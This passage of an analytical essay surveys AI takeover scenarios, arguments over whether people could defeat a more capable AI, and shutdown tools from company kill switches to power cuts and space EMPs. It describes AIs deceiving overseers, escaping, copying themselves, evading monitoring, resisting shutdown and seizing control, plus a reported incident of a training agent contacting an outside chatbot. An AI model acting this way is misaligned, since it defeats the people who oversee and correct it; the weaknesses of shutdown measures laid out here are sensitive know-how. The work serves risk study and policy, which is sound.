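The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, written by the same person as that comparison, describes the longest struggle in this group. It branches off from *AI 2027* in mid-2026, when somebody releases a capable AI model that anyone can download. People set copies loose, some carelessly and others on purpose, and the copies rent or steal computing power and multiply. Governments notice and quickly form teams to hunt them down, but removing every copy would mean closing most of the world's data centres, which no economy could bear. So governments go after the most harmful copies first and start monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power.

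About 100,000 AI copies are running by November 2026, and about a million by the following spring. In November, 70% of them are only trying to earn money, often for whoever launched them, and 3% have destructive goals. Most attacks on infrastructure fail because the AIs are about as good at hacking as human professionals and lack the computing power to improve themselves much. The constant trouble gives governments a lasting reason to cooperate, and America and China cooperate more closely when Agent-4 later becomes a threat. The story ends in "negotiated coexistence", with two politically balanced halves of the world under a superintelligence bound by treaty. People survive and keep some power, but they never regain the control they had at the start.

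*AI and Leviathan*, another of the four stories in *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, also begins with weak AIs escaping onto the internet. Countries take control of computing and telecommunications, online platforms check that their users are human, and strong states absorb failed ones. These measures limit the escaped AIs to a minor role until some engineers apparently build a superintelligence without much care. In both stories, people hold out for a long time only because the AIs are fairly weak. The slowdown ending is the only case here in which people beat an AI that is better than they are at research, and they act while it is still inside a company's data centres.

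The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), subtitled *Plan A*, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments avoid a fight with AI by acting before any takeover and delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe a verified deal that bans "intelligence explosions", in which AI rapidly builds better AI, followed by a cautious decade of work on alignment. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that AI companies would have to be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work. That openness should also help people notice trouble sooner. One reader objected that restricting giant data centres won't be enough if somebody publishes a method for building a superintelligence on modest hardware.

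### Is the outcome settled before the fighting starts?

The table leaves out the older stories above and *AI 2040*, which has no takeover. It lists each remaining scenario by the name of its AI or its setting.

| Story | What people notice, and when | What they try | How it ends | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent-4, race ending** | Signs of sabotage, within weeks | Quick fixes | Extinction | A vote, over two years before the attack |
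| **Agent-4, slowdown ending** | The same signs, within weeks | Isolating, questioning and shutting down the AI | A small committee keeps control | A vote, with no fight |
| **Agent-4, with rivals** | Signs of deception, within weeks | Tests, then a shutdown order | A treaty shares power with AIs | An unnoticed theft before the order |
| **Washington exercise** | An open revolt, at once | A worldwide shutdown | Players judge that they have lost | Copies survive the months of shutdown |
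| **Sable** | A plague, but never the AI behind it | Cures designed by the same AI | Extinction | An unnoticed escape, months before the plague |
| **U3** | A collapsing world, after the pathogens | Resistance by survivors | Defeat | An unnoticed escape and a surprise attack |
| **Rogue replication** | Escaped AIs, early on | Hunting the worst copies, monitoring computing | Negotiated coexistence | No single event |

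In five of the seven stories, the deciding event comes before any open fighting. These include the slowdown ending, in which people win. In the Washington exercise, everyone already knows there is a conflict, and the outcome depends on whether the shutdown happens faster than the AI's copies spread. Only the rogue replication story has a long open struggle whose result stays in doubt.

The response also fails at a different point in each story. In the race ending, the committee has the warning but doesn't act on it. In the version with rivals, the President acts, but the order can't reach a copy in China. The Washington players can reach the servers but need months to shut them down, and Sable's victims never learn that there is anything to switch off. A better alarm would therefore help in only some of these stories. The emergency powers that British researchers want for ministers might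 have shortened the shutdown in the Washington exercise, but the committee in the race ending already has the authority it needs.

Five out of seven is weak evidence about real conflicts because these stories aren't independent. Five of the rows start from *AI 2027* or one of its branches, and the stories of Sable and U3 come from elsewhere.

### What a story can and cannot establish

A good scenario can show that a path to disaster, or to safety, is internally consistent. One such path is enough to answer anyone who says they can't imagine how an AI could take over. Writing a scenario also forces the writer to be specific. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their task to predicting the chess moves of a much better player, but they say that working through the details gave them a much better sense of the strategic situation.

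A scenario can't show how likely its path is. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this in *Resources for Part II*, an online supplement to their book. Each choice in a story may look plausible, but after a few of them the whole path becomes very unlikely. If a story needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only about an 11% chance.

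They reply that many paths can lead to the same outcome. If 20 separate paths each had a 3% chance and all ended in extinction, extinction would have a 60% chance. The arithmetic is sound, but describing one path doesn't establish that the other 19 exist. According to SuperSummary, the book presents only the ending of the Sable story as a prediction. Support for that prediction has to come from the general argument that people would lose to a superintelligence, which the story can only illustrate.

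Kokotajlo and colleagues took more trouble than most to make AI 2027 a forecast. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and they wrote one period at a time without aiming for a particular ending. They reached the race ending first. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome, and they say that it makes optimistic technical assumptions. So the race ending better represents their forecast, and they didn't necessarily think the two endings were equally likely. The dates are also less firm than the title suggests. In a November 2025 note, they explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for AI that matches people in every area, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

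An author's choice of how strong to make the AI can settle the outcome of the story. *What if Agent-4 breaks out* states that preparedness doesn't really help against a superintelligence unless people have solved alignment. That may be right, but a story that assumes it can't be evidence for it. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that their story could have taken Sable almost straight from the overnight run to superintelligence. They consider such a leap entirely possible, but they thought readers would find it less plausible, and they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario.

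Writers can also choose to make the AI weaker. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the makers of a video version of the story gave Sable abilities closer to those of current models. Their Sable reasons in ordinary text and runs as many separate copies instead of one vast mind. They did this partly to show that a dangerous situation might not need a major technical breakthrough. The change makes the premise easier to accept, but the makers still decided what their weaker Sable could do without being stopped.

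Writers also choose how well people respond. The committee in *AI 2027* votes whichever way the ending requires, and Vitalik Buterin objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario keeps everyone else's defences roughly the same while the leading AI advances rapidly. A writer could as easily invent officials who quickly find every copy of the AI, but few would, because a story in which someone notices a problem and promptly fixes it has no plot. Stories of gradual loss of control, such as Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, are hard to tell for the opposite reason, since they may contain no moment when somebody notices. Fiction probably includes both kinds of outcome less often than it should.

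Scenarios are more useful for testing plans than for estimating odds. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, recommends testing policies against a range of futures to find those that work in several. An emergency plan that relies on switching off one company's data centres would work in the slowdown ending but not in the version with rivals, where a copy has already left the country. In the Sable scenario, nobody would think to use it.

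## Could people defeat an AI more capable than they are?

The general argument that people would lose to a more capable AI starts from the claim that AI will become far more intelligent than people. It could then predict and exploit them, so they couldn't control it, bargain with it or fight it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, traces these steps in the words of four speakers. Nobody has fought a superintelligence, so both supporters and critics of the argument rely on analogies, arithmetic and the laws of physics. Most of them assume the AI is hostile and ask only whether it would succeed.

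### A better player

In *We'd Lose*, chapter 6 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make their version of the argument by comparing a superintelligence to Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human player. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains, anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even though its moves are unpredictable. A superintelligence might likewise win with a strategy or technology that no human has thought of. If so, people's inability to imagine a winning strategy is not evidence that none exists.

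*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes a second comparison, between a cavalry regiment from 1825 and a modern army. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person, because the switches in computer chips flip far faster than neurons fire. At a thousand times human speed, an AI would do about four years of thinking while officials spent 36 hours confirming an alarm. It could also remember far more than a person and copy itself in minutes.

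Such an AI would start out confined to computers, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to reach the physical world through people it pays, persuades or blackmails, and later through hacked infrastructure and robots. Getting money may be the easiest step. They cite Truth Terminal, a language model that posted requests on X for funds to rent a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency donated by its audience.

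Many people who dislike the book accept this part. The Argument's critical review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, treats it as the book's strongest argument. The reviewer agrees that people would be doomed if they built a superintelligence that could carry out long-term plans and didn't particularly want them to live happily.

However, these analogies leave out the resources each side starts with. Both players in a chess game start with the same pieces, and Stockfish would lose to a competent amateur if it started with few enough of them. The modern army's soldiers are about as intelligent as the cavalry, and they win because they already have weapons that took generations of experiments and a great many factories to produce. The army comparison therefore supports the claim that a large lead in technology decides a battle, but it doesn't show how quickly intelligence alone could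 produce that lead.

Kraus argues that intelligence is not the same as power and that it is unclear how fast even a superintelligence could do scientific research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it would learn much more than people do from existing data, run advanced simulations, and design its inventions to work despite any remaining uncertainty. It would also use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that these methods could greatly speed up research, but doubts that they would make it easy to invent something like microscopic factories that copy themselves, especially for an AI only moderately better than people. This position seems fair, since better reasoning reduces the number of experiments a researcher needs, but nobody knows by how much.

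### Winning by numbers

In a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run a large grant-making foundation, argued that AIs wouldn't have to be smarter than people to defeat them. The post assumes an AI that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer with enough machines to train one could run an enormous number of copies.

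The figures come from a framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and are for an AI that arrives around 2036. They are given in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

1. Training the AI takes 10³⁰ operations.
2. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second.
3. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.
4. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so 10¹⁶ seconds is roughly 300 million years.

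The developer could thus run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. If training took a year, the same machines could run all 300 million copies at once. If it took three months, the machines would have to be four times as powerful, and they could run over a billion at once. The estimate also depends heavily on how much computing it takes to train the AI relative to running a copy. If each copy took ten times as much computing to run, the developer could run only 30 million for a year.

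Recent estimates based on actual hardware are in a similar range, though they measure different things. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) compared how much text AI models process in a day with how much a person gets through by reading, thinking and writing. They concluded that OpenAI could already run tens of millions of "digital workers", but only on a narrow set of tasks. In October 2026, a report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimated that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open ones. Those chips have many owners, so no single company could run nearly that many. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will run about a million superintelligent copies by the end of 2027 on 6% of its computing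 power. Each would think 50 times as fast as a human, so together they would do as many hours of thinking as 50 million people.

The size of the AI population in Karnofsky's argument is therefore no longer far-fetched. It is more doubtful that each copy could do the whole range of a skilled person's work, and that the copies would act together. Karnofsky assumes that they would, to see what would follow.

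Karnofsky acknowledges that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off servers, and that if the AIs' hostility became obvious, people could attack the few places where most servers are. The AIs would therefore need an "AI headquarters" where they could work safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent it for them, or the AIs might appear to work for a company while using its machines for their own ends. From there they could earn money, recruit more people and develop weapons, until attacking them became as unattractive as attacking a small, well-armed country.

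Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution. People who want to overthrow a government mostly avoid isolated revolts that are sure to fail, then move quickly once they see a chance to win together. Building only a few AIs might not prevent a similar uprising by AIs, because a single escaped AI could still rent or break into many computers.

Karnofsky calls his account of how AIs would avoid shutdown speculative, and he doesn't estimate how long any step would take. He makes a good case that people would be in serious trouble if hundreds of millions of capable AIs turned on them together. He tells us much less about the months when the AIs would still be acquiring a headquarters, which is when people would have their best chance.

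### Limits that apply to any mind

Some obstacles don't get weaker as the attacker gets cleverer. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater hypothesise that engineers could build reliable defences on three kinds of limit: some calculations need more steps than any computer could perform, a message can't reveal information it doesn't contain, and moving or making physical things takes time and energy. Gruetzemacher's proposal for barriers that would hold against a superintelligence draws on their work at RAND.

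In one example, two people, Alice and Bob, want to exchange a message that an AI named AIvan is trying to read. Each time the example makes AIvan more capable, Alice and Bob add another layer of defense.

1. AIvan can find secret keys stored on a computer, so Alice and Bob move their keys offline.
2. They put their equipment inside Faraday shielding, a conductive enclosure that blocks the radio signals through which electronics can leak information.
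3. They adopt post-quantum algorithms, which are codes designed to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones.
4. Finally, they assume that AIvan might even discover new physics, and they switch to a one-time pad, a list of truly random numbers as long as the message, which they use once and destroy.

The third layer depends on mathematical problems that nobody has proved to be hard, so a sufficiently good mathematician might find a shortcut. The one-time pad doesn't have this weakness. Suppose Alice wants to send HOLD, and the pad tells her to move the four letters forward by 3, 17, 9 and 22 places in the alphabet. She sends KFUZ. AIvan would get HOLD by guessing those numbers, but it would get FIRE by guessing 5, 23, 3 and 21. Every four-letter message matches some set of numbers, and every set is equally likely, so AIvan can't work out from KFUZ alone which message Alice sent, however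 intelligent it is.

AIvan can still try to get the pad from Alice. Vermeer and Heitzenrater count people as a weak point that can bypass the rest of the system, but argue that persuasion is uncertain, that a failed attempt may expose the AI, and that a system can require several people to approve an action. If AIvan had a 50% chance of persuading each of five keyholders and needed all five, its chance of success would be about 3%, assuming the attempts were independent. But if one forged order from a general would convince everyone who was open to it, the chance might stay close to 50%.

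More than a decade ago, Yudkowsky tested a simpler version of this problem by playing an AI locked in a box and trying to talk another person into letting it out. Yudkowsky often succeeded, which suggests that a single human gatekeeper is a poor defence. The tests provide little evidence about a chain of gatekeepers who all have to agree.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater want each layer of defence to use up the attacker's time, computing power or energy and to make detection more likely, so that people have longer to respond. They don't promise that the defence would be unbreakable. In the earlier timeline, such layers would shorten *D*, the time to detection, and postpone *P*, the point of no return.

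Critics have replied that this underrates the scale and speed of the threat. Several of the proposed safeguards have already failed against human attackers. The Stuxnet computer worm, for instance, reached equipment at an Iranian nuclear site that was not connected to the internet. Defenders would also have to protect much more than messages, because an AI could do harm through nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, water supplies, food, power stations and self-driving cars. An AI that killed 1% of humanity might frighten the rest into submission. Checking and rechecking so many systems could take years, which people wouldn't have if AI improved quickly. An AI that made a discovery comparable to the atomic bomb might not need to break into any systems.

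The example also covers only secrecy. A one-time pad hides what a message says, but AIvan can still cut the line, or change letters on the way if it can guess what Alice wrote. Defenders can add a check that reveals tampering, but mathematics can't guarantee that the message will arrive. Many attacks on infrastructure aim to stop it from working, and secrecy doesn't help against those.

Even so, hardening helps against any AI, whoever built it, and few other defences do. A laboratory that won't release a dangerous sample without three people in the room is harder for any AI to exploit. By contrast, a company that makes its own AI safe does nothing about a careless rival or a criminal with a downloaded model.

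### Killing everyone and taking control

An earlier RAND study by Vermeer and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by Vermeer, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* describe their findings on three methods an AI might use.

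| Method | What an AI would need | RAND's finding |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear war** | A government that gives it a role in launch decisions, or the ability to deceive the people who make them or take over the systems they use | No plausible route to extinction |
| **Engineered disease** | The ability to obtain, design, produce and spread pathogens, with people or capable robots to do the physical work, and a way to reach isolated survivors | Extinction can't be ruled out |
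| **Climate manipulation** | Control of chemical manufacturing on a huge scale, while hiding its purpose, its actions and their effects | A true extinction threat, though the AI's part in it is unclear |

Even if all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads exploded, some people would probably survive and could rebuild, because people are so numerous and spread out. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The researchers thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would cut themselves off. Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone either, since people could move towards the poles, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An attacker could also combine methods,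 for example by using nuclear weapons on the survivors of a plague.

In every case, the AI would need to have the goal of causing extinction, control key physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep operating without human maintainers. The last may be the hardest at present. The RAND researchers expect that if a plague killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI depends on would almost certainly shut down while isolated communities were still alive.

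The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. The same share of today's world population would be about a million people. The group adds that an AI has no reason to limit itself to the three methods RAND chose, and that once in control, it could take as long as it liked over anything else.

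One commenter correctly replied that RAND had deliberately limited its question to extinction. But an AI that wanted only to rule wouldn't need to meet two of RAND's four requirements, including the one that looks hardest today. It wouldn't have to intend extinction or survive without human maintainers, because it could order people to do the maintenance. The study is therefore good evidence that people are difficult to exterminate, but very little evidence that they would win a conflict with AI.

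The Rotterdam figure isn't a reliable guide to how easily people would submit, either. It leaves out the soldiers who died in the days of fighting before the surrender, and the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already broken through their defences. Allied armies also ended the occupation within five years, whereas nobody would come to humanity's rescue.

### Who would have the new technology?

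*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) points out that the belief that a hostile superintelligence would wipe people out depends heavily on technology that favours the attacker. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, supports the objection about static defences in *AI 2027* by noting that, in the race ending, medicine can cure cancer and ageing by 2029, but a year later people have little more protection against a plague than they have now. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay with replies in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

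Buterin considers defences against each of the AI's main weapons. For disease, he suggests that better ventilation and ultraviolet light might cut transmission by a factor of 4, instant tests that prompt infected people to isolate by a factor of 3, and a general boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. If the effects multiply, transmission would fall by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. A person with measles infects up to 18 others in a population without immunity, so with these defences each case would lead to about one more at most, and the outbreak would stop growing. The calculation assumes that nearly everyone has the equipment, and an engineered pathogen could spread better than measles.

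Buterin expects software makers to counter hacking by using the same bug-finding AI as attackers and fixing the flaws before release. Over time, that would favour the defender. The supporting graph of falling error rates deserves limited trust because it comes from a survey that an AI tool compiled, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it. To resist persuasion, people could have a personal AI that warns them when another AI is manipulating them. It could be useful even if it were somewhat weaker than the persuader.

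All this works only if local authorities run physical security without depending on the hostile AI, if that AI can't hack every defence at once, and if it hasn't convinced people they don't need defending. Even then, Buterin doesn't predict a clean victory, but a good chance that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an AI that already had a lot to lose.

Kokotajlo replies that in the race ending, misaligned AIs would build the defences. The leading companies have absorbed or beaten their competitors, and nobody has an AI of similar strength that is loyal to people. The AIs in charge could produce many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop the AIs themselves.

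Tom Davidson, another researcher, suggested a way to catch this. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences, ask human experts for their own 50, and be suspicious if the AI's list left out a good idea. Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on what the omission meant. Outsiders can already list reforms OpenAI could adopt to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, but its failure to adopt them hasn't convinced everyone that it has bad intentions.

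They also disagree about how large a lead would decide the conflict. Kokotajlo fears that friendly AIs six months behind would lose. Davidson thinks six months would matter much less, because building factories and equipment on a large scale takes years, however good the designs are. Kokotajlo also argues that surviving the first attack isn't enough. Even if France protected its power grid and networks perfectly, he argues, it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones from the world's two largest economies.

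Kokotajlo concedes that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in *AI 2027*, which was meant to be short and simple, and that slower AI progress would leave more room for defensive technology. But once governments trust a deceptive superintelligence, he thinks the AIs are "the superior player AND they have the better hand of cards".

Kokotajlo's argument is stronger within the race ending, where the AIs that could help are all on the same side. Buterin's is stronger as a criticism of the choices that lead there, since people in the essay still have several years to avoid depending on one AI for everything. Neither has worked out the alternative in detail. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a scenario in which the defences succeed, and predicted that trying would show how hard it is to build them in time.

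### What the answer depends on

Much of the disagreement is about how large the gap in capability would be. If an AI seized a small, isolated country as a base but could design only somewhat better drones and rockets, the combined forces of America and China would crush it. If it were as far ahead of them as a modern army is of cavalry, they wouldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly have the second kind of AI in mind, while Buterin's personal advisers and filters would work best against the first. Current systems may be some way short of either. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported in September that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had judged them incapable of causing a loss of control. According to Axios, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, gaining access to real-world systems and evading control.

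Numbers matter less than whose side the AIs are on. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would be a very different threat if half of them were working for the defence. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a collection of historical parallels, describes how Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztec Empire with a small force, partly by allying with peoples who resented its rule. Either side in a conflict between people and rogue AIs might divide the other in the same way. In the comments on Buterin's essay, Davidson argued that people could offer an AI a reward for exposing the others, and that courts and contracts would make their promises more believable than those of an AI that was breaking the law to seize power. Lukas Finnveden answered that people probably wouldn't offer enough, and that once the AIs were capable enough, people could no longer tell which one was telling the truth.

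People also have leverage as long as AI depends on their work. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an AI that is hostile, greedy and so strong that people can't escape it. Even then, it takes only part of what they produce, because they can threaten to produce no more than they need to live on. The threat wouldn't work against an AI that can run its own mines, factories and power stations, which robots could make possible sooner. RAND warns policymakers that millions of robots may one day be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

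More preparation time would help defenders install filters, repair software and add human approvals. These preparations are especially important because an AI that has already spread looks hard to fight. In a separate analysis, Vermeer concluded that existing technical tools for fighting one are unlikely to be reliable. But people will also spend the extra time building robots and handing more of the economy to AI, so ten more years would improve their chances only if they secured infrastructure such as power stations faster than they automated it.

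## What could be switched off, and how quickly?

Most plans for fighting a rogue AI rely on switching something off. President Trump has said that people will "always have something to stop them", and imagined it as "a little gear". The main difficulty is that a powerful AI system runs on many computers at once, so it has no single plug, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) pointed out when it reported the remark in September.

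The tools for switching off an AI system differ enormously in how much else they disrupt. A company can stop one job on its own machines and inconvenience only its researchers. Stopping a system that has spread around the world might require a government to disable equipment that billions of people depend on.

### A company halting its own models

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A job here is any task that uses a model, such as training it, testing it or having it process data, and it must repeatedly request output from the company's servers. When someone orders a job stopped, Control Room marks it as ended and the servers reject its next request. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the delay of up to 35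 seconds arises because the servers rely on a recently stored copy of each job's permission. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

The stop takes effect in the servers, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write an off switch into a program. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output also halts if the Control Room system itself goes down. If that works as intended, an AI that disabled the system would halt its own output.

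The 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order, and deciding to give it can take much longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of the company's monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. If both steps took all the time allowed, the halt would be complete just over an hour after the activity was detected, and the 35 seconds would be about 1% of that time.

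Stopping an agent took longer in a real incident on 20 September, when one in training contacted a chatbot outside OpenAI, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Monitoring software detected the contact within 15 minutes, a person began checking it three minutes later, and the job stopped about two and a half hours after that. An instantaneous off switch would have shortened the total very little.

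OpenAI has since removed the human decision in one situation. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically while the software pages the security team. The company told Axios that it eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". This would shorten *R*, the time people need to react, by letting software decide, including other AI models that read the monitored model's reasoning and actions. Automation is a fairly easy choice for research jobs because a false alarm only loses some work, but few people would want software to decide whether to shut off a city's electricity.

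Control Room is also limited to research. The models that OpenAI sells to the public run on a separate setup, with its own arrangements for withdrawing them. Before a public release, staff use a new model in their daily work, where it can access the internet, internal messages, and the company's code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this step as a large change in risk, and at that stage it relies less on isolation and more on alignment and monitoring.

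Stopping a model's output also can't undo what the model has already done. Messages it sent will already have arrived, and an ordinary program it started on someone else's computer may keep running. Most importantly, OpenAI can refuse requests only on servers it controls, so even a perfect 35-second halt wouldn't stop a stolen copy like Agent-4's in China.

### A ladder with the power supply at the bottom

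If the developer can't stop a system, other people have to. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), sets out six levels of response, each less precise and more costly than the one before.

| Rung | Action | Who would act | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Detect and monitor the AI's activity | The developer, or the firm using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
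| **2** | Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and cancel its access | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has passwords or accounts that no person knows about |
| **3** | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers outside the developer's control |
| **4** | Shut down the building | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
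| **5** | Force others to disconnect the site from networks | Companies that carry or exchange internet traffic, and the operator of the site | Many private firms have to act, a single missed connection matters, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| **6** | Disconnect the site from the electricity grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

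Control Room, a tool for shutting down the model, is on the third rung. Colgan and colleagues already see signs of weakness above that rung. AI agents in tests may have been able to avoid monitoring, and some have obtained and used accounts that their operators didn't know about.

People would consider cutting the power only after everything else had failed. Colgan and colleagues give four ways the other measures could fail. The developer might refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or might be unable to. The AI might have turned the company's own passwords and monitoring against it. Or people might not agree in time that they had lost control.

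A capable AI could cause all four of these together by deceiving or pressuring the people responsible, even though the combination would be extremely unlikely if they were independent accidents. Colgan and colleagues call the combination "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange".

In their deliberately undramatic example, a medium-sized firm licenses a model from a leading developer, adapts it for commercial cybersecurity work, and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the agent hacks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments from them disguised as consulting fees. It falsifies the firm's records so that they look normal. The developer of the original model has a contract with the firm but no technical way to stop the adapted version.

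Colgan and colleagues consider an AI system that runs on machines people could in principle find. It is dangerous enough that people would want to stop it quickly, but not so dangerous that officials would set the law aside. Colgan and colleagues chose this middle range because a power cut would be most useful there. They acknowledge that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened.

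### Could the authorities lawfully pull the plug?

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an escaped AI's power fast enough, and they call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop". If private companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts.

They identify five reasons an order to cut the power could fail today, including difficulty finding the machines, backup power on the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties.

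The machines running an AI system are harder to find than the machines used to train one. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so many more sites could do it, and those sites are smaller and less conspicuous. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that control over energy is most useful where dangerous AI depends on large, concentrated and visible sites, such as those for training. Control over electricity may therefore be more useful for slowing or monitoring the development of AI than for catching a system that has already escaped.

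Data centres have backup power to keep them running when the grid fails, which makes them harder to switch off. In two recent events, a data centre lost its grid connection and kept running on its own backup supply. If a suspect site shared its grid supply with the surrounding district, cutting that supply could leave homes and shops without power while the AI kept running on generators. Somebody would then have to enter the site and turn the generators off, or stop fuel deliveries and wait for the fuel to run out.

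A new law could remove some of the legal uncertainty. SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a ‘kill switch’ after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026) reported in July that members of Congress were preparing a bill to let the government trigger an emergency shutdown of harmful AI models. But Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. An official with undisputed power to order a shutdown would still need to know where the system was running and have someone able to switch off the generators there.

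The emergency powers that British researchers want for ministers would also remove only part of the delay. Setting the law aside in a national emergency wouldn't be enough either, because the government would still have to find the machines.

Colgan and colleagues caution that their analysis applies only to an AI that couldn't quickly set itself up elsewhere, and they note that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. If an AI can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

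Rough arithmetic shows how hard this condition is to meet. If the files that make up an AI model take up one terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits), a data-centre connection that carries 10¹⁰ bits per second could send them in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. An order that took effect in 35 seconds would interrupt the transfer if somebody gave it promptly. A decision that took two and a half hours would come far too late, as would nearly any court order. The main thing that could slow the AI down is that it would still need suitable chips at the other end.

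### Nuclear explosions in space

Once copies of a rogue AI were running in many countries, people would need a tool with global reach. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three: an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI that would fight the rogue one. Vermeer chose them because the United States might conceivably use them alone and at short notice. The paper assumes that the AI has spread worldwide or probably will, and that officials have already determined that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic danger. It does not cover more local measures, such as dividing networks or cutting power to particular data centres, or attempts to deter or persuade the AI.

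A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that induces sudden high voltages in metal. Vermeer focuses on the fast first part of the pulse, which is the most dangerous to electronics. Its field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, so a metal part one centimetre long would pick up about 500 volts (50,000 × 0.01), which could permanently damage small components connected to it.

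One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half the maximum strength. A strong pulse, meaning more than 75% of the maximum, reaches only about 100,000 square kilometres, an area slightly larger than Portugal. Vermeer's estimates follow from that figure:

- **The contiguous United States** covers about 8 million square kilometres, and an area of that size would need roughly 50 to 100 explosions.
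- **A tenth of the world's land** is about 15 million square kilometres, which would need 15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

The explosions couldn't all happen at once, because the upper atmosphere has to recover between them and nobody knows how long that takes. Each warhead would also need a suitable design and a vehicle to carry it to the right place. Fewer warheads would be needed if weaker pulses were enough, or if the targets were a limited set of data centres. But Vermeer points out that if people knew where the targets were, cutting their power would probably do less harm.

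Even a strong pulse might not destroy the computers. A building with metal walls and no windows reduces the field about tenfold, so the same one-centimetre part would pick up only 50 volts. Large computing sites may be especially well shielded, and many modern devices have some protection against static electricity. No practical test short of setting off a real pulse would show how much damage one would do.

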